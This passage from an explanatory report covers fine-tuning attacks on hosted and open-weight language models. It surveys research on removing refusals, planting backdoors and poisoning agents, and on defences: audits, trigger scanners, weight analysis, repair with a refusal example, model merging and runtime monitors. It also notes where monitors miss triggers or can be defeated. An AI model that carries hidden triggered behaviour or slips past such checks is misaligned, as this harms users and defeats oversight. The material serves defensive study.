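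Such limits have some effect. The ten identity-changing examples did little damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo in a short training run, and Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed more poisoned examples when the training steps were smaller. But removing refusals takes very little training. Six updates removed most of Llama 2's refusals, and few honest customers could teach a model anything useful in fewer. A limit on distance also applies equally in every direction, so it slows a harmless change of tone as much as a loss of refusals.

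Limiting repeated passes would mainly affect customers with small files. A customer with ten examples needs repeated passes, unlike one with 10,000, because a single pass may amount to only a few updates. Capping the number of examples would do little to stop a malicious customer, who may need only ten. The cap would also have to count earlier jobs if the service lets customers continue training an adapted model.

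Limits look more useful when combined with other defences. Tuned hardening sometimes worked against the weaker TamperBench attack, which had at most 64 updates and 2 percent harmful data. A provider can enforce the limit on updates but can't enforce the share of harmful data unless its screening works, so the combination would mainly protect honest customers whose files are contaminated. A provider can also limit repeated attempts. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack and kept the worst result, whereas a hosted customer would have to pay for 40 jobs and submit each to the provider's checks.

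The publisher of an open-weight model can recommend the same limits but cannot enforce them. People who download the weights choose their own loss, step size and stopping point, and can leave out the safety examples. As Hossain and colleagues point out, only protection built into the weights before release goes with the model. They ran a preliminary test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model without special hardening, which scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT after training on 64 harmful examples.

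## Whether damage can be found and repaired after training

After training, a provider can question the adapted model, compare it with the original and retrain it before anyone uses it. Tests can reveal a general loss of refusals, and a little more training can often restore them. Backdoors are much harder to find, and the evidence about removing them is mixed.

### What a clean test result shows

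Suppose a provider gives an adapted model 300 prompts and sees no harmful answers. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, and each result is independent, its chance of passing all 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance drops to 5 percent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The provider can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. With $n$ prompts the limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts. At a failure rate slightly below 1 percent, a product that handles 100,000 requests a day would still give almost 1,000 bad answers.

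The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the provider draws the 300 prompts at random from ordinary use, and one request in a thousand is dangerous, there is a 74 percent chance that the sample contains no dangerous requests. In that case, a model that no longer refused anything would pass. Safety tests use collections of harmful requests for this reason, but those won't reveal a model that recommends crimes in answer to harmless questions. A provider therefore needs to test with both harmful and harmless prompts.

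The more harmful answers a judge misses, the higher the failure rate that a clean test result could hide. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* tested three chat models as judges, and they caught between 6 and 65 percent of harmful answers. If a judge that catches 65 percent finds no harmful answers across 300 prompts, that result puts the failure rate below about 1.5 percent. With a judge that catches 6 percent, the same result only puts the rate below about 17 percent.

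A clean result on random prompts is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 300 random prompts have a 0.03 percent chance of including it, and 100,000 have about a 10 percent chance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, found that larger models were easier to poison. On a standard test of ordinary computer commands, the study's finished poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command and did about as well as agents trained on unpoisoned text.

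### Auditors who can read the training file

An auditor who has read the customer's examples has a better idea of what to ask the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. Claude could read the training examples, question the original and adapted models, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests before scoring the risk from 0 to 10. The paper tested it on eight attacks and five benign training jobs, all on OpenAI models. The attacks included identity-changing examples, insecure code with and without a trigger, and number lists from a misaligned teacher model. A content filter would have passed these attacks because each example looked harmless by itself.

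The table gives the percentage of audits of malicious jobs that raised an alarm, at three rates of false alarms on honest jobs.

| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard harmful requests | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Question both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Read the file | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Read the file and question both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
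| The same, and adapt the standard requests to what the file suggests | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All of these, with summaries of the whole file and the ability to run code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten auditors and a supervisor, who read the file and question both models | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

The standard requests, which resemble the tests that providers already run, did poorly on their own. Adapting them to the file more than doubled the detection rate. Summaries of the whole file helped the auditor notice a small share of bad examples in a large dataset. The number lists were the hardest to detect.

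The result that Egler and colleagues emphasize, 56.2 percent detection at a 1 percent false alarm rate, is fragile. They ran 100 audits of honest jobs for each set of tools, so 1 percent is a single false alarm. When the auditor had all the tools, detection rose from 6.2 percent with no false alarms to 56.2 percent with one. Five honest models are also too few to represent a provider's customers. If these rates held in practice and 50 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag about 28 of the malicious jobs and 100 of the honest ones.

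Some of the false alarms were reasonable. For example, models trained on ordinary Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, and the auditor detected the change. Such an alarm would justify repairing the model, but it would be unfair to suspend the customer because of it.

### Looking for a trigger in the weights

A firm that downloads a model usually doesn't get its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft for such models. The scanner gets a model to repeat text memorized in training, which often includes poisoned examples, and picks out recurring phrases as possible triggers. It then ranks these phrases by how strongly they capture the model's attention, how predictable they make its output, and whether fragments of them have the same effect. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or what the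 backdoor does.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent, by the same calculation as for the 300 prompts. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a broader defence.

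The scanner's first step depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples, and some backdoors leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this step on a model whose trigger was a topic written about in a particular style. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found triggers hard to recover even when the defender knows what the attacker wants. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Two of the recovery methods search for text that breaks a model's refusals. They never recovered the planted trigger because they kept finding other text that also worked. A third method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights that carry out refusals, recovered it 42 percent of the time.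 The poisoned models' refusals were also easier to break in general, so a provider might notice that something was wrong without learning what the trigger was.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Every model has many harmless behaviours that depend on a cue, such as replying in Spanish when asked, and a general search for backdoors would flag a lot of them. Microsoft's results suggest that their view is too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed output, though it may be right for subtler ones.

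Another approach doesn't run the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the adapted ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_v$ with its mean $m_v$ and standard deviation $d_v$ in a handful of clean versions:

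$$z_v = \frac{s_v - m_v}{d_v}.$$

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest $z_v$ was part of the trigger. In a related test, the method flagged none of six clean models. A hosted provider could easily find the necessary comparison models, since other customers have trained many versions of the same original model.

These results come from two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Methods that analyze weights may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a detector whose AUROC, the probability that it scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one, fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors for LoRA adapters have also reached an AUROC of 1.00, but one of them needed 400 clean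 and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration.

Finding the trigger doesn't show where the backdoor is in the model's weights. Khilar restored every weight the method examines to its original value, and the attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time.

### Repair with a single refusal

A model's lost tendency to refuse harmful requests is easier to restore. Zhang and colleagues trained models for ten more passes after the customer's training, using one dangerous request paired with a refusal. They chose this example from 256 candidates, seeking one that would bring the model back toward the original on harmful requests while keeping it close to the customer's version on the customer's task.

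The first row of the table gives each original model's attack success rate in percent. The other rows give the rate after the customer's training and then after the repair.

| Customer's training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| Identity-changing examples | 84.5 → 0.0 | 81.8 → 15.5 | 90.3 → 9.7 |
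| Backdoor, with the trigger present | 92.7 → 0.0 | 82.4 → 18.2 | 92.7 → 10.6 |
| Conversation summaries (harmless) | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |
| Summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 99.1 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 17.0 | 99.1 → 10.6 |

On the three customer tasks Zhang and colleagues tried with these models, the repair lowered performance by at most 0.3 points. It also worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4.1, whose rates after harmful training were above 95 percent. For GPT-4.1, they had to use ten refusals because OpenAI's service accepts no fewer. Ten examples are also enough to break a model. Repairing Llama 2 took a minute or two on one graphics processor.

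The choice of example made some difference. In a Llama 2 model that complied with 95.2 percent of harmful requests, a refusal to help with malware cut the rate to 16.4 percent, and a refusal to help with an unspecified illegal act cut it to zero. Using more refusals added little safety and made the model worse at the customer's task.

### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the gradient of the refusal example. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition splits the gradient into simple components,

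$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are directions and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the component, from largest to smallest. The share of the gradient in the first $k$ components is

$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

A matrix in these models can have thousands of components, but the first 20 accounted for 86 percent of the gradient in Llama 2 and 92 to 95 percent in the other open-weight models. A gradient concentrated in so few components is called low-rank.

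The gradient's low rank is weaker evidence than it seems, because each token in a training example adds at most one component to a matrix's gradient. Any short exchange therefore has a low-rank gradient, whether or not it concerns safety. Two other results are more informative. The main directions in the gradient of one general refusal overlapped heavily with those of the average over all 256 candidates, scoring 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals therefore push the model in much the same direction, which is consistent with a shared general readiness to refuse. Moving the weights along only the first 20 directions also restored refusals.

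When that correction was smaller than about 0.8 on the researchers' scale, Llama 2 still answered many harmful requests. Above 1.2, it refused so many ordinary requests that its task score fell quickly.

### Gaps in the evidence for repair

Mistral and Qwen refused more often after the repair than they had before the customer's training. That is an improvement if the extra refusals are all of harmful requests, but Zhang and colleagues' main tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The tests therefore don't show whether the repair would bring back over-refusal in a model that a customer had trained to stop it.

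The backdoor test also covered only one planted behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, which a refusal example directly opposes. There is little reason to expect the same repair to remove a backdoor that makes a shopping assistant favour one brand, because that behaviour involves no refusals. Two of the backdoors were also poorly hidden. Before the repair, Mistral complied with 45.5 percent of harmful requests without the trigger, and Qwen with 58.2 percent, so an ordinary safety test would have caught both.

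The repair still worked against one attack designed to anticipate the repair example. The method remains largely untested against attackers who know all of it and train against it.

### Backdoors that outlast clean training

Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade slowly as training continued on clean data. Hu and colleagues found much less fading. After planting backdoors in the original training text, they put each model through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. For the model with 4 billion weights, the table gives the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

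| After | Trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests | Rare trigger that the attacker has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0 | 13.1 |
| DPO | 91.3 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The backdoor was barely visible before supervised fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format of requests to an agent. Clean training therefore made the backdoor usable. Hu and colleagues suggest that the later stages taught the model to act as an agent without correcting the false belief that determined when it ran the command.

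The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Hu and colleagues used about half a million poisoned documents, compared with a few hundred in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, and their use of 32 attempts makes a weak backdoor look stronger. When they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 in a single training run, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean supervised training greatly weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, but later reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened what was left.

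Safety training has a mixed record too. In 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments found that standard safety training did not remove harmful behaviour that depended on a trigger. A follow-up, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, concludes that such models are more confusing than its researchers first thought, and that others should check how far similar findings depend on the details of an experiment. A backdoor may not survive further training, but a provider would be reckless to assume that brief training on clean data has removed it.

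### Removing a backdoor by merging models

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a backdoor removal method for an honest customer who doesn't trust the training service. The customer sends the service data and gets back a trained model that may contain a backdoor. To clean it, the customer trains a second copy of the original model on about a tenth of the data, then merges that copy's weights with those of the returned model.

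A simplified version shows why this could work. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $u$ the change that teaches the task and $v$ the change that plants the backdoor. The suspect model is $\theta_0 + u + v$ and the clean one is roughly $\theta_0 + u$. Their average is

$$\theta_0 + u + \tfrac{1}{2}v,$$

which keeps the task and halves the backdoor. At half strength, the backdoor may no longer be able to change the answer. Lethe blends the weights along a curve instead of taking a plain average, and it also adds neutral dictionary definitions of words in each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

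Chen, Sun and colleagues tested Lethe against eight attacks on five models with up to 7 billion weights, and ran a few more tests on models with up to 13 billion. One attack on Llama 2 worked every time, even after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, but Lethe cut its success rate to 3.1 percent. The hardest case was a chat backdoor in a DeepSeek model, where the rate fell from 75 to 16 percent. Performance on clean prompts usually changed by less than 3 points, though in one chat test it dropped from 93 to 79 percent. Preparing the clean Llama 2 model and merging it took 19 to 34 minutes.

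A table in the paper lists success rates of 15.3 and 13.5 percent for attackers who knew how Lethe works, but the text gives 8.59 percent for what appears to be the same kind of test. All three rates are far below the original 100 percent, but too high if a backdoor could do serious damage by succeeding once.

Lethe is less useful for few-example personalization. A tenth of a 100-example file is ten examples, which may be too few to teach the clean model the task. If the customer trusts the original model and all its own examples, training again with a different provider would be simpler and cost very little. The method also doesn't suit a provider facing a malicious customer, because the provider has no clean version of that customer's data. It makes most sense for a firm that can't afford to repeat a large training job.

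### Safeguards while the model is in use

Some damage will get past both tests and repairs, so providers also need ways to limit it. The main options protect different people.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on outputs | Openly harmful answers, whatever caused them | Computing, delay and some blocked harmless answers |
| Monitoring by account | A customer who repeatedly misuses a model | Customers' privacy and reviewers' time |
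| Separate adapter for each customer | One customer's changes affecting other customers | Extra memory and more complicated software |
| Checks on an agent's actions | Harmful commands, even if nobody knows the trigger | Slower work and more requests for approval |
| Withdrawal of the model | Further harm after the provider learns of a problem | An interruption to the customer's product |

An output filter is the broadest of these safeguards, since it doesn't depend on how the model lost its refusals. But it offers little protection against answers that look ordinary, such as slightly wrong medical advice or a biased recommendation. Monitoring by account helps against a malicious customer, but much less when an outsider has poisoned an honest firm's data, because the firm's users are then making normal requests. Separate adapters keep the damage from reaching other users, but they don't protect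 people who use the damaged adapter.

Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. A backdoored agent has to issue a command before it can do harm, so software can block the command or ask a person to approve it. Approving every command would be tiresome, so a firm might require approval only for risky ones, such as those that run a program from the internet.

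A provider can also watch for signs that a trigger has activated a backdoor. Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of its sleeper-agent models, using general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The classifiers predicted the hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although their training data contained no information about the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.992 in one test on language models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) chooses what to monitor from the weight changes made by fine-tuning. According to Khilar, this method flagged 56 to 100 percent of triggered prompts with at most 1 percent false alarms, but it can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data.

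*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that needs less computation, for services that already use a small draft model to speed up a large one. The draft model predicts the next tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. A backdoor makes the large model's answer hard for a clean draft model to predict, so the large model rejects many more tokens. Most false alarms came from short answers, where a few bad predictions can look like a pattern. The method needs a draft model that hasn't learned the same backdoor.

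Even a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag 10,000 out of a million clean requests a day, too many for people to review. If the customer's model uses a LoRA adapter, the provider could instead answer flagged requests with the adapter switched off. The user would lose the house style for that answer but would also avoid any backdoor that the customer's training had added.

A model can be withdrawn only after someone notices the problem. A provider that hosts the model can then switch every user back to the original or an earlier version, if it has kept one. It can't take back answers that people have already acted on, so it also needs records of who used the model to warn them.
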